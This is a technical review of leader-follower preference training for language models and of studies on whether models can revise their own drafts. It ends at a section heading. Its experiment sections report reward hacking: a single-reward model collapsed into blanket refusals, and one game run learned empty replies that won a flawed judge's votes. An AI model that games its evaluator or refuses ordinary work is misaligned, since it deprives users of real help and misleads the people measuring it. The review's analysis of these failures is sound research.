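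Only the Follower can represent a cycle, because the Leader's scores put the drafts in a single ranking. For the three groups without penalties, A scores 0.40, B 0.35 and C 0.25, so A ranks above C even though 60% of readers prefer C. A Bradley–Terry reward with that order would wrongly predict that most readers prefer A to C. The Leader's scores don't make that prediction, because they measure how well each draft does against its strongest rival. Voting theorists call this the minimax or Simpson–Kramer rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest.

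With a heavier penalty on the Follower, the score changes from a draft's worst result to its average result against the reference model's replies. If the reference model is equally likely to write each summary, the scores are:

| Weight of the Follower's penalty (τF) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Very large | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

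At a weight of 1, the Leader already prefers B. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons also ranks B first, because in this case both rank answers by their average win rate. In this example, the Leader's choice differs from that of a single reward only if the Follower is free to look for strong replies.

Using the worst case also means that a single error by the judge can change the Leader's choice. If the judge estimates that 70% prefer C to A when the true share is 60%, A's score without penalties falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The Leader then switches to B, although the judge was right about every other pair.

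When there is a Condorcet winner, the unpenalised Leader writes it, because no reply beats it. The Follower's best reply is then to repeat it. Like Nash learning, the game produces varied responses when preferences form a cycle at the top, and otherwise produces the response the majority prefers.

### What two answers offer a reader

Pásztor and colleagues argue that the second turn helps when a model that learned from a whole population serves one user, who can reject an answer and ask for another. They measure success by the chance that one of the answers is the user's favourite.

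In the three-group population, the Leader writes A and the Follower replies with C, so 65% of readers get their first choice. Two independent samples from the Nash mixture give only 55% of readers their first choice, partly because both samples are often the same summary. With three equal groups, the case that Pásztor and colleagues work out, the figures are 67% and 56%, and a third answer raises them to 100% and 70%.

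The comparison looks different if other ways of producing two answers are included. These are the results for the 40/35/25 population:

| How the answers are chosen | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, then Follower | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Independent samples from the Nash mixture | 34.5% | 55% | 69% |
| Samples from the Nash mixture, without repeats | 34.5% | 67% | 100% |
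| Fixed list: A, then B, then C | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Preventing repeats alone raises the Nash mixture to 67%, slightly better than the Follower. Always showing A and B reaches 75%. When the groups are equal, any two different summaries reach 67%, so that example cannot separate the benefit of the game from the benefit of not repeating an answer.

The Follower misses the best pair because its objective is to beat the draft, not to find what dissatisfied readers like most. Of the 60% who prefer C to A, more than half would have liked B even more. But C is safer, because everyone whose first choice isn't A prefers C to A, whereas B would be worse than A for the 25% who rank the summaries C, A, B. Counting only first choices misses this advantage.

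These figures assume that the user sees both answers. If a product shows only the revision, 25% of readers get their first choice and 40% get their last, compared with 40% and 35% if it shows only the draft. The revision still wins the head-to-head comparison, because 60% of readers prefer it to the draft.

### When should revision stop?

A user who dislikes both answers can ask for another, and the Follower then revises its own revision. In the three-group population, it moves from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Majorities of 60%, 75% and 65% prefer each new answer to the last, so a judge would record three improvements in a row, even though the third revision returns the original summary. Within a cycle, a majority always prefers some other answer, so the process needs a stopping rule from outside the game.

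The Follower cannot detect the loop because it is given only the prompt and the latest answer. It can also miss an answer that would end the loop. Suppose a fourth summary, D, beats each of the other three by 52 to 48. D is the Condorcet winner, and the Leader would write it. But if the process starts from A, perhaps because another model wrote the draft, the Follower replies with C, which beats A by 60 to 40. It then continues to B and back to A without reaching D, because at every step another answer beats the current one by more than D does.

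The judge in Pásztor and colleagues' main experiments discourages the Follower from repeating the draft, which could otherwise serve as a signal to stop. Each of the judge's five reward models votes for the draft whenever the draft scores at least as high as the revision. An unchanged answer therefore gives the draft all five votes, the worst possible result for the Follower. Even when the draft is good, the Follower does better with any revision that wins at least one vote.

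The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of answers. When Pásztor and colleagues let their models produce up to five, the average preference score levelled off after the second. Letting the user decide when to stop is closer to the purpose of the method, but a rejection gives the Follower no information beyond the need for another answer. Pásztor and colleagues suggest, as future work, using user feedback during revision.

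A judge can also compare all the candidates, instead of accepting each revision that beats the previous answer. *CoBG* (2026), a system that writes and revises board game rulebooks, stops revising when its critic finds no flaw. Otherwise it generates several revisions and chooses the one that beats the most others. One revision beats another only if the judge prefers it in both orders of presentation. The system breaks ties by rating and then by position in the list, so there is always a winner, even when preferences form a cycle. In a cycle of three, however, each candidate beats exactly one other, so the system falls back on a single score in the case where pairwise comparisons were supposed to replace it.

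### Training both roles in one model

The backward solution requires a sum over every possible answer, which is impossible for a language model. Pásztor and colleagues approximate it with StackelbergGDA (gradient descent ascent). At each step, the algorithm adjusts the Leader to raise the objective and the Follower to lower it. The Follower has the larger learning rate, so it stays close to its best reply as the Leader changes. The Leader can then learn from something close to the score s(x, y), instead of adapting to a Follower that has not yet learned to find a draft's weaknesses.

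To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues use their shared network for language models. It drafts an answer to every prompt in a batch and then revises each draft. The judge returns p, the probability that people prefer the draft to the revision. Because a shared network has only one learning rate, they multiply the Follower's part of the loss by a factor κ, in place of the ratio between separate learning rates for the Leader and Follower. In their main comparison, they tried κ values of 1, 5 and 10 and chose 5.

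The loss they print for a single prompt is

−(p − τL · kL) · log π(y | x) + κ · (p − τF · kF) · log π(y' | x, y)

π is the shared network. The factor kL is the draft's probability under that network divided by its probability under the reference model, and kF is the same ratio for the revision. Training lowers the loss by changing the two log probabilities, while treating the bracketed terms as fixed weights.

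The signs in front of the brackets are correct because the minus sign makes drafts more likely when they tend to win, and the plus sign makes revisions less likely when the draft tends to beat them. For draft A and revision C, p is 0.40. Pásztor and colleagues allow subtracting a baseline from p to reduce noise. With a baseline of 0.5 and the penalties left out, both players get a weight of −0.10. Training then makes A less likely as a draft and, five times as strongly, makes C more likely as a reply to A. A can still become more likely relative to drafts B and C, because they lose to their best replies by more.

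The penalties inside the brackets do not match the objective. The Follower minimises p plus its penalty, so its bracket should add the penalty to p. The printed minus sign gives a smaller weight to revisions that the Follower already writes more often than its reference does. Training then suppresses those revisions less, so the penalty encourages drift from the reference instead of preventing it.

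Both penalties should also use the logarithm of the ratio. If the trained model makes every token of a 500-token answer 5% more likely than the reference does, the ratio is about 39 billion and its logarithm is 24. With the penalty weight of 0.001 that Pásztor and colleagues chose for their main comparison, the penalty is 0.024 with the logarithm and 39 million without it, while p is never more than 1. The experiments could hardly have worked with a penalty of 39 million, which suggests that the mistake is in the printed formula, not the code. A wrong sign would be harder to notice, because the term with the logarithm is only 0.024.

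The Leader's part also lacks the Follower's penalty, the same term that is missing from the score in the proof. A loss that follows from the objective is

−(p + τF · log kF − τL · log kL) · log π(y | x) + κ · (p + τF · log kF) · log π(y' | x, y)

Formenti and colleagues derive their gradients for the general game using log ratios and these signs, and include the Follower's penalty in the Leader's payoff.

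The algorithm generates two answers per prompt, as most Nash learning methods do. It needs less computation than Nash-MD, which generates text from a blend of two models. Pásztor and colleagues note that it also avoids the memory that PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, needs to estimate the value of partial answers, and that newer RLHF methods that avoid this too need at least as many samples as it does. When the model is in use, each revision requires generating one more answer.

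### What the convergence proofs cover

In the idealised case, the algorithm adjusts the probability of every answer directly and keeps the two players separate. The objective is then concave in the Leader's policy and convex in the Follower's. Pásztor and colleagues conclude from standard results for such problems that the average of all the policies visited during training approaches the equilibrium. The number of steps needed to get within an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε².

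The guarantee covers the average policy, not the final one, which could keep moving around the equilibrium. Developers normally deploy the final model. To use the average, they would have to save earlier versions and pick one at random for each request. Pásztor and colleagues list this as a limitation and ask whether mirror descent, the technique behind Nash-MD, could give a guarantee for the final policy.

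Formenti and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges. It multiplies each answer's current probability by a factor that grows with the answer's payoff, and also pulls the policy back toward its reference. The Follower converges first, because its best reply to each draft doesn't depend on the Leader. The error in the Leader's score for a draft is exactly τF times the KL divergence between the current Follower and the best one, so it shrinks as the Follower improves.

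The proof requires positive penalties and learning rates that satisfy

0 < ηL · τL < ηF · τF ≤ 1

where ηL and ηF are the two players' learning rates. The bound on the Follower's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηF · τF at each step, and the bound on the Leader's eventually by 1 − ηL · τL. If ηL · τL is 0.01, a hundred steps multiply that second factor down to 0.37, and five hundred bring it below 0.01. Weaker penalties slow the guaranteed progress unless the learning rates rise to compensate. With no penalty at all, the case in which the Leader can settle on one fixed draft, the theorem doesn't apply.

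Neither proof covers a language model. A network's output probabilities depend on its parameters in a complicated way, so the objective need not be concave or convex in those parameters. If the players share one network, every update to the Follower can also change the Leader's drafts. Even with separate networks, Formenti and colleagues found that training in their disagreement game was often unstable and very sensitive to the two learning rates. The usual remedy of starting with a low rate did not solve this, so they also started the players at equal rates and gradually raised the Follower's to 2.5 times the Leader's.

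## Did the trained reviser beat single-reward training in experiments?

The convergence proofs do not cover language models, so the practical case for the leader-and-follower game depends on experiments. Pásztor and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At the three smaller sizes, they also trained models on a single reward, and their judge preferred the Follower's revisions each time. Those wins are weak evidence, because at the smallest size the single-reward model had learned to reply with a stock refusal. Against Nash learning, which also uses a preference function, the Follower had a clear lead only at the smallest size.

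### The half-billion-parameter models

In the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model from Alibaba. The prompts came from HelpSteer2, the dataset of 11,826 rated dialogues used to build the judge's five reward models.

One version learned both roles of the game, another learned through Nash-MD, and the third learned through RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which stands in for standard RLHF. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the average reward of the others. Here the reward was the average of the five reward models' scores.

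Each run lasted 1,000 steps of 32 prompts. The researchers tried several settings for each method and kept the version that the judge most preferred to the original model. All three methods did best with the highest learning rate and the weakest KL penalty tested, which also leave a model the most freedom to exploit the judge.

The final models then competed with one another on the same judge. Each figure is the share of votes that the model in the row won against the model in the column:

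| | Original model | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The judge casts five votes per comparison, so the Follower's 65.6% against RLOO means it won an average of 3.3 votes out of five, not that it won on 65.6% of the prompts. A revision that beat its draft three votes to two every time would score 60%, about what the Follower achieved.

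The Leader and Nash-MD tied. Against the original model, the Leader did 4 to 5 points better than Nash-MD on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while Nash-MD did better on complexity and verbosity, where the judge favours simpler and shorter answers. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that once Nash-MD beat the original model on every criterion, it kept improving on those where it could still easily beat itself.

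### Does the Follower respond to the draft?

In theory, the Follower has an advantage because it reads the answer it must beat. A further experiment allows a rough check of this, in which Pásztor and colleagues gave every model drafts from every other model, with the same instruction to improve them.

The trained Follower won a majority of the votes whichever model wrote the draft. The other models, which had no training in revision, did less consistently well. The original model won 54.9% of the votes against its own drafts but only 36.3% against Nash-MD's. Nash-MD won 49.3% against its own drafts, so a second turn alone did not improve its results.

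However, the Follower did almost as well against answers it had not read:

| Opponent | Follower revises the opponent's answer | Follower revises its own Leader's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| RLOO | 66.5% | 65.6% |
| Nash-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% |

Reading the opponent's answer adds less than one point in each row. The original model and RLOO write weaker drafts, which may hide some of the benefit by giving the Follower worse material to work with. But the judge rated Nash-MD's drafts as highly as the Leader's, and reading them still added only 0.6 points.

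The Follower therefore seems to have learned to write answers that this judge generally prefers, more than replies that target a particular draft's weaknesses. That would make sense if preferences between the answers it could write were close to the Bradley–Terry form, because the best reply would then be the same for every draft. Comparing prompts whose answers form preference cycles with prompts whose answers do not would test this directly, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

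The gap between the Follower and its draft also depends on κ, the weight on the Follower's part of the training loss. When κ was 1, the Leader won 76.1% of the votes against the original model on held-out prompts and the Follower won 78.4%. When κ was 5, the value used in the main comparison, the Leader won 72.3% and the Follower 80.6%. The gap grew by 6 percentage points, but 3.8 of those came from the Leader's drafts getting worse rather than the Follower's revisions getting better.

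### The lead over Nash learning disappears in larger models

Pásztor and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters:

| Share of votes won | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower against RLOO | 65.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Nash-MD against RLOO | 60.7% | 80.3% | 82.7% |
| Follower against Nash-MD | 59.4% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| Leader against Nash-MD | 50.3% | 37.7% | 36.2% |
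| Follower against its own draft | 60.5% | 68.7% | 68.8% |

At both larger sizes, the game needed a draft and a revision to match Nash-MD's first attempt. It also trained for 2,000 steps, compared with 1,500 for Nash-MD. RLOO trained for 1,000 steps because, according to Pásztor and colleagues, it converged earlier.

They argue that a lower κ could bring the Leader closer to Nash-MD, though it might make the Follower worse. They also note that the 3B Leader was still improving when limited computing power forced them to stop training. They report no margins of error, so a lead of one or two points for either method is weak evidence that it is better.

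Nash-MD, which has no second move, beat RLOO by about as much as the Follower did. The Follower's large lead over the reward-trained models therefore probably came from something it shares with Nash-MD, which also trains directly on the judge's votes.

### What the single-reward model had learned

The RLOO model did badly because it had become deterministic, which has little to do with preference cycles. When Pásztor and colleagues sampled several answers from the 0.5B version, it kept returning a generic apology that it could not discuss political topics and an offer to help with something else.

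Although the RLOO model had stopped answering, the judge still gave it 59% of the votes against the original model, which answered normally. RLOO won 89% of the votes on complexity and 85% on verbosity, but only 39% on correctness and 32% on helpfulness. Two of the five reward models favour simple and short answers, so a brief refusal gets nearly two of the five votes from them alone. The Follower's 65.6% against RLOO was therefore won against refusals.

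The collapse shows that training on a single reward can fail badly with this judge, but using one score per answer may not be the cause. RLOO also maximised the average of five scores, while the comparison counted votes. Suppose an answer scores 10 points higher than its rival on verbosity and 1 point lower on each of the other four attributes. Its average is 1.2 points higher, but it loses the vote by four to one. RLOO training favours that answer, while training on votes discourages it.

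The experiments don't include RLOO trained on either a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the votes or the share of votes that each answer wins against the original model. Either would be a closer comparison because it would keep one score per answer while matching the goal of the other methods.

A stronger KL penalty might also have prevented the collapse. Pásztor and colleagues tried penalties 10 and 100 times as strong, but they chose between the runs by the judge's score, which rises when a refusal wins votes. At 1.5B and 3B, RLOO won 60% and 59% of the votes against its starting models, almost the same as at 0.5B. This would fit a similar collapse, although they quote the refusal only for the smallest model.

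### The game collapsed in one run too

Training on votes does not prevent this kind of failure. When Pásztor and colleagues tested values of κ on the 1.5B model, they got their highest score with κ = 1, where the Leader and the Follower each won 85% of the votes against the original model. They won by answering every prompt with a short, empty reply that invited the user to ask for more, such as an offer of "detailed insights on technical topics like that".

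Pásztor and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting on verbosity and complexity. That can only be part of the explanation, because those two attributes carry at most 40% of the votes. To reach 85%, the empty replies must also have won at least 75% of the votes on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so the reward models for those attributes scored empty replies above real answers most of the time. RLOO's refusal lost the votes on helpfulness and correctness, so the game's empty replies exploited the judge more effectively.

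For the 0.5B models, Pásztor and colleagues chose the settings of the run that did best with the judge. The same rule would have picked this run at 1.5B, but for the larger models they used a κ of 5, citing their tests of different values. They kept the collapsed RLOO model in the main comparison.

The judge also barely distinguished between two of the original models. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 50.4% of the votes against Qwen2.5-3B, which is from the same family and has six times as many parameters. Some of this may be by design, because the judge penalizes long and complex answers, which a larger model may write more often. But most of the judge's reward models also predicted human ratings poorly. The experiments used the same judge to train the models, choose the settings and decide the results, and no people compared the final answers.

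### Two attempts against one

The Follower's answer takes two generations, a draft and a revision, while RLOO and Nash-MD use one. Pásztor and colleagues describe the Follower's improvement as substantial for one additional generation. A competing method could also use a second generation to produce another answer and let the judge keep the better one.

A simple calculation indicates how much choosing between two drafts might help. Suppose a model writes two independent answers, the judge keeps the one with more votes, and the kept answer competes with a third answer from the same model. If all five reward models always agree, the kept answer wins 67% of the votes, because each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best. If the five votes are independent, it wins 56%, and if three reward models always oppose the other two, it wins 53%. The Follower won 60.5% of the votes against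 its own draft, which is within this range. The Follower does have the practical advantage of not needing a judge when the model is in use.

Pásztor and colleagues partly meet the objection by giving every 0.5B model the same number of attempts, from one to five. RLOO, Nash-MD and the original model write independent answers, while the Follower keeps revising the latest one. These are the average scores against the original model:

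| Answers per model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, then Follower | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Nash-MD | 72.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| RLOO | 59.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 36.6% | 33.8% |

The original model also gets more attempts from left to right, so a falling score does not mean that a model's answers got worse. RLOO's score falls because it keeps repeating its answers, while each new answer improves the original model's chances.

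The game outscores Nash-MD by 5.5 points when each has two attempts and by 1.2 points when each has one. This wider lead is the best evidence that the second move adds something beyond a second try. The gain comes from the attributes that matter most for quality. Going from one answer to five raises the game's score from 67.0% to 80.3% on correctness and from 69.2% to 79.1% on helpfulness, but lowers it from 71.4% to 59.2% on complexity.

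The scoring method may overstate how useful it is in practice to make several attempts. For each attribute, that attribute's reward model picks the best of the available answers, so the helpfulness score compares each side's most helpful answer and the verbosity score compares each side's least wordy one. These can be different answers to the same prompt. The method assumes a user who cares about one attribute, reads every answer and always recognises the best one. It does not measure the quality of the final revision, which may be the only answer a user sees.

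The test also covers only the smallest models. At 1.5B and 3B, Nash-MD tied with the Follower even though it wrote only one answer and the Follower wrote two. Nash-MD would probably win if it also had two attempts and a judge to choose between them.

### The 8B model and an outside judge

Pásztor and colleagues evaluated their largest experiment on two outside benchmarks, which answers the objection that the training judge also decided the results. They started from Tulu 3, an open 8B model that had so far been trained only on example responses. During training, a 70B model called Skywork-Critic compared the drafts with their revisions.

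The first benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. This judge tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate that reduces this bias. The second, IFEval, uses programs to check whether an answer meets the requirements in its prompt, such as a word limit or a closing phrase. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement.

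| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before preference training | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Tulu 3 trained with DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.2% | 37.0% | 71.5% |

The Follower scored about 9 points higher than the Leader on both AlpacaEval measures, although neither had trained against the GPT-4 judge. This is stronger evidence than the votes in the smaller experiments, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. The result still relies on one language model's judgments in place of people's.

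The comparison with single-reward training is less clear, because the result depends on whether scores are corrected for length. The single-reward method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also relies on Bradley–Terry. The DPO model started from the same version of Tulu 3 and used the same prompts. On the length-controlled measure, the Follower beat DPO by 11 points and the Leader beat it by less than 2. On the raw measure, DPO beat the Follower by 6 points and the Leader by 15.

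The two methods also used different training data. DPO used answers and feedback from frontier models, while the game used the model's own answers and Skywork-Critic's judgments. Pásztor and colleagues did not train an 8B model with RLOO or Nash-MD against the same judge, so the Leader's rise from 8.8% to 35.0% could be due as much to a strong judge and fresh answers as to the game.

On IFEval, revision made the answers worse. Of the benchmark's 541 prompts, the Leader's drafts met every requirement on about 388 and the revisions on about 335. At least 53 drafts that passed must have failed after revision.

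Most of this loss was present before any training in the game, when Tulu 3 scored 67.5% answering directly and 59.9% with the Follower's prompt. Training then added 4 points to the draft's score and 2 to the revision's, so the gap widened slightly. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be responsible for the loss. An opening line such as "Here is an improved version" is unlikely to explain it, because the scoring also accepts answers that pass once the first line is removed.

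They report that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can restore the lost accuracy, and they propose combining it with the game. This would bring back a score for each answer that a program can check for correctness.

### Later comparisons

The game has had little independent testing. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar name for a different idea, in which a language model plays against a worst-case distribution of preferences. Neither player revises a draft in that game, so its results are not evidence about the Follower.

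Formenti and colleagues came closest to a replication. They retrained the game and Nash-MD on the same 2,000 prompts, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B. A preference model guided the training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, evaluated the answers to 500 new prompts, comparing each pair 11 times in random order. The two models were not fully independent, because DeepSeek had also labelled the preference model's training data, but the language models could not train against DeepSeek directly.

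DeepSeek judged the Leader's answer better than Nash-MD's 54.9% of the time. In the original experiment, the Leader won only 37.7% of the time against Nash-MD at the same size. With 500 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is at most 2.2 points, so that choice is unlikely to explain the new result. Results could also vary between training runs.

Several differences could explain the reversal. Formenti and colleagues trained for 63 steps, whereas the original runs lasted 1,500 steps for Nash-MD and 2,000 for the game. They also updated all the model's parameters, while Pásztor and colleagues trained a small set of added ones. Nash-MD might have led in the original runs partly because it trained longer there, against the same judge used to evaluate it.

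A third model in the comparison makes the Leader's win harder to interpret. Formenti and colleagues trained their own Leader only to avoid answers on which several preference models disagreed, with no reward for being preferred. It also beat Nash-MD 54.9% of the time, and it won 50.7% against the Leader from the preference game. Learning what people prefer may therefore not explain why the game's Leader beat Nash-MD. Both Leaders might simply have stayed closer to a competent original model, but the comparison did not include that model.

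The evaluation did not include the preference game's Follower or a model trained on a single reward, so the original claim that the trained reviser beats single-reward training still lacks an independent test. A separate experiment by Formenti and colleagues suggests that training the Leader can help the Follower. In their disagreement game, a Follower that trained with an adapting Leader passed 35.1% of IFEval's prompts, compared with 28.3% for one that trained with a frozen Leader. If the same holds for preferences, training a reviser on a fixed set of drafts would take less compute but produce a worse reviser.

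## Can a model improve its own draft, with or without training for it?

The Follower learned to revise by training against a judge. Chat models will also revise when asked, and two 2023 studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this improves their answers.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, comment on its faults and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. The prompts included a few worked examples, but the model had no training for the task and no feedback from anyone else. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. These are the results for GPT-4:

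| Task | Draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Using all of 20–30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two dialogue figures add up to 100 because they are the draft's and the refined reply's shares of the same vote. The refined reply won about 75% of comparisons, 25 points above an even split, although the table seems to show a gain of 49. The 20-point average combines gaps like this with ordinary changes in accuracy. Still, a 3-to-1 win is large, and it contrasts sharply with the maths result.

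Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. They used school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA:

| Share of correct answers | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
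|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell in every row when models revised their answers without outside help. For the last column, the researchers checked each answer against the key and asked for another attempt only if it was wrong. Earlier studies that reported gains on reasoning had used the same method.

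When a model revises only the answers that are wrong according to the answer key, it never loses a correct one, so even random guessing helps. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with up to two random guesses among the untried options, it would have reached 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it scored by reviewing its reasoning.

### Why the two studies disagreed

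Self-Refine raised the three models' maths scores by at most 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, where ChatGPT said everything looked good for 94% of the problems. A wrong step in a calculation can look just like a right one, whereas in a dialogue the model only has to notice that a reply meant to be about table tennis doesn't mention it. Huang and colleagues suggest the same explanation, and accept that self-revision may work for style and safety, where models can judge their own answers better.

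The first prompts also differed in how fully they described the task. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them. ChatGPT then had to identify the missing ones in the feedback step, and its coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, in capitals, the first draft covered 82% of the concepts, and Self-Refine lowered that to 75%. Most of the original gain had come from giving the model this requirement.

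The evidence that review makes answers *worse* is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help. GPT-3.5's accuracy on everyday knowledge fell sharply after a prompt told it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its maths score fell by half a percentage point after one review, or one question out of 200.

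### Finding a fault and fixing it

Both studies used short tasks and models from 2023. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 harder problems in 11 fields. The problems include essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam, as well as mathematics and statistics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items describing what a good answer contains. GPT-4.1 marks each answer, which passes only if it satisfies every item.

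This is a strict standard. If the items were independent, a model that satisfied 89% of them would pass only 31% of the problems.

Each model had five turns. In one setting, it received only a request to refine its last answer and could stop when it saw nothing more to improve. In the other, it received a list of the checklist items it had missed. These are the pass rates, published in November 2025:

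| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, with missed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points. When given a list of the items they had missed, most of the large models passed 90%, although GPT-5 did not. The smallest models could not use the list well, so they had trouble fixing the missed items as well as finding them.

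Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to identify them. Identifying a fault requires knowing the criteria and noticing which ones an answer misses, and a further test measured the two separately. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist after its first answer, without marking which items it had missed, and it reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. Knowing the criteria added 44.5 points, and learning which ones it had failed added another 19. For Llama-3.1-70B, the two steps added 44 and 21 points. Not knowing the criteria was a bigger obstacle for both models than failing to notice that an answer didn't meet criteria they knew.

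Huang and colleagues' criticism of Self-Refine applies here too. The models saw the checklist only after writing a first answer, so including it in the original prompt might have produced some of the same improvement. The checklists also often come from a reference answer, so an item can reveal part of the solution. When Lee and colleagues revealed half of the items a model had missed, the model fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

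Self-Refine's failures support the same conclusion. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 attempts at code and maths in which refinement had not helped. In 33% of them, the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

### When a second pass pays off

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the balance depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

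Δ = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Here A is the share of drafts that are correct, R is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and H is the share of correct drafts that it spoils. When Llama-3.1-70B answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, 89.3% of its drafts were correct. Revision repaired 35% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 5.4% of the correct ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because there were about eight times as many correct drafts as wrong ones. A model whose drafts are correct 90% of the time has to repair wrong drafts at nine times the rate at which it spoils correct ones to break even.

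Better models therefore have less to gain from revision, even if they are equally good at it. They may also be worse at correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of theirs, because stronger models make deeper errors.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The maths result looks better than Huang and colleagues' result, but some of the gains were over very poor drafts. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, while the older Llama-2-70B scored 62% on its first attempt in Huang and colleagues' test. The second pass may mainly have given the smaller model another chance to work through the problem.

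The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, using the same draft answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change made more answers wrong than they corrected.

One remedy is to choose which drafts to revise. Zhang trained a classifier to do this from signals such as the model's confidence in its draft. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. In another case, selective revision left accuracy at the drafts' 56%, when always revising would have raised it to 84%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

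Alternatively, the model can decide when to stop, but it often stops too soon. Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, ran Self-Refine on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than those of 2023. In the standard version, the model usually approved its first draft and stopped. In a second version, the prompt told the critic to look for the weakest step and hidden assumptions, and not to approve anything before the third draft. The scores date from June 2026:

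| Benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine, free to stop | Self-Refine, at least three drafts | Vote over eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (HLE-Verified, 100) | 48.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% | – |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench, 175) | 77.1% | 80.6% | 82.3% | – |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond, 198) | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| Visual puzzles (BabyVision, 388) | 19.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

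With no answer key and no training for revision, the longer version beat a single answer on all four benchmarks, getting 29 more of the 861 questions right in total. So the negative result from 2023 does not hold for every later model, even on questions with a right answer. But the experiment changed both the critic's instructions and the number of drafts, so we can't tell which helped.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, past a certain point, small models become less accurate as self-correction gets longer. Among the models that Lee and colleagues tested, those that revised for more turns tended to score lower, but that may only mean that weaker models are slower to stop.

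### Training a model to correct itself

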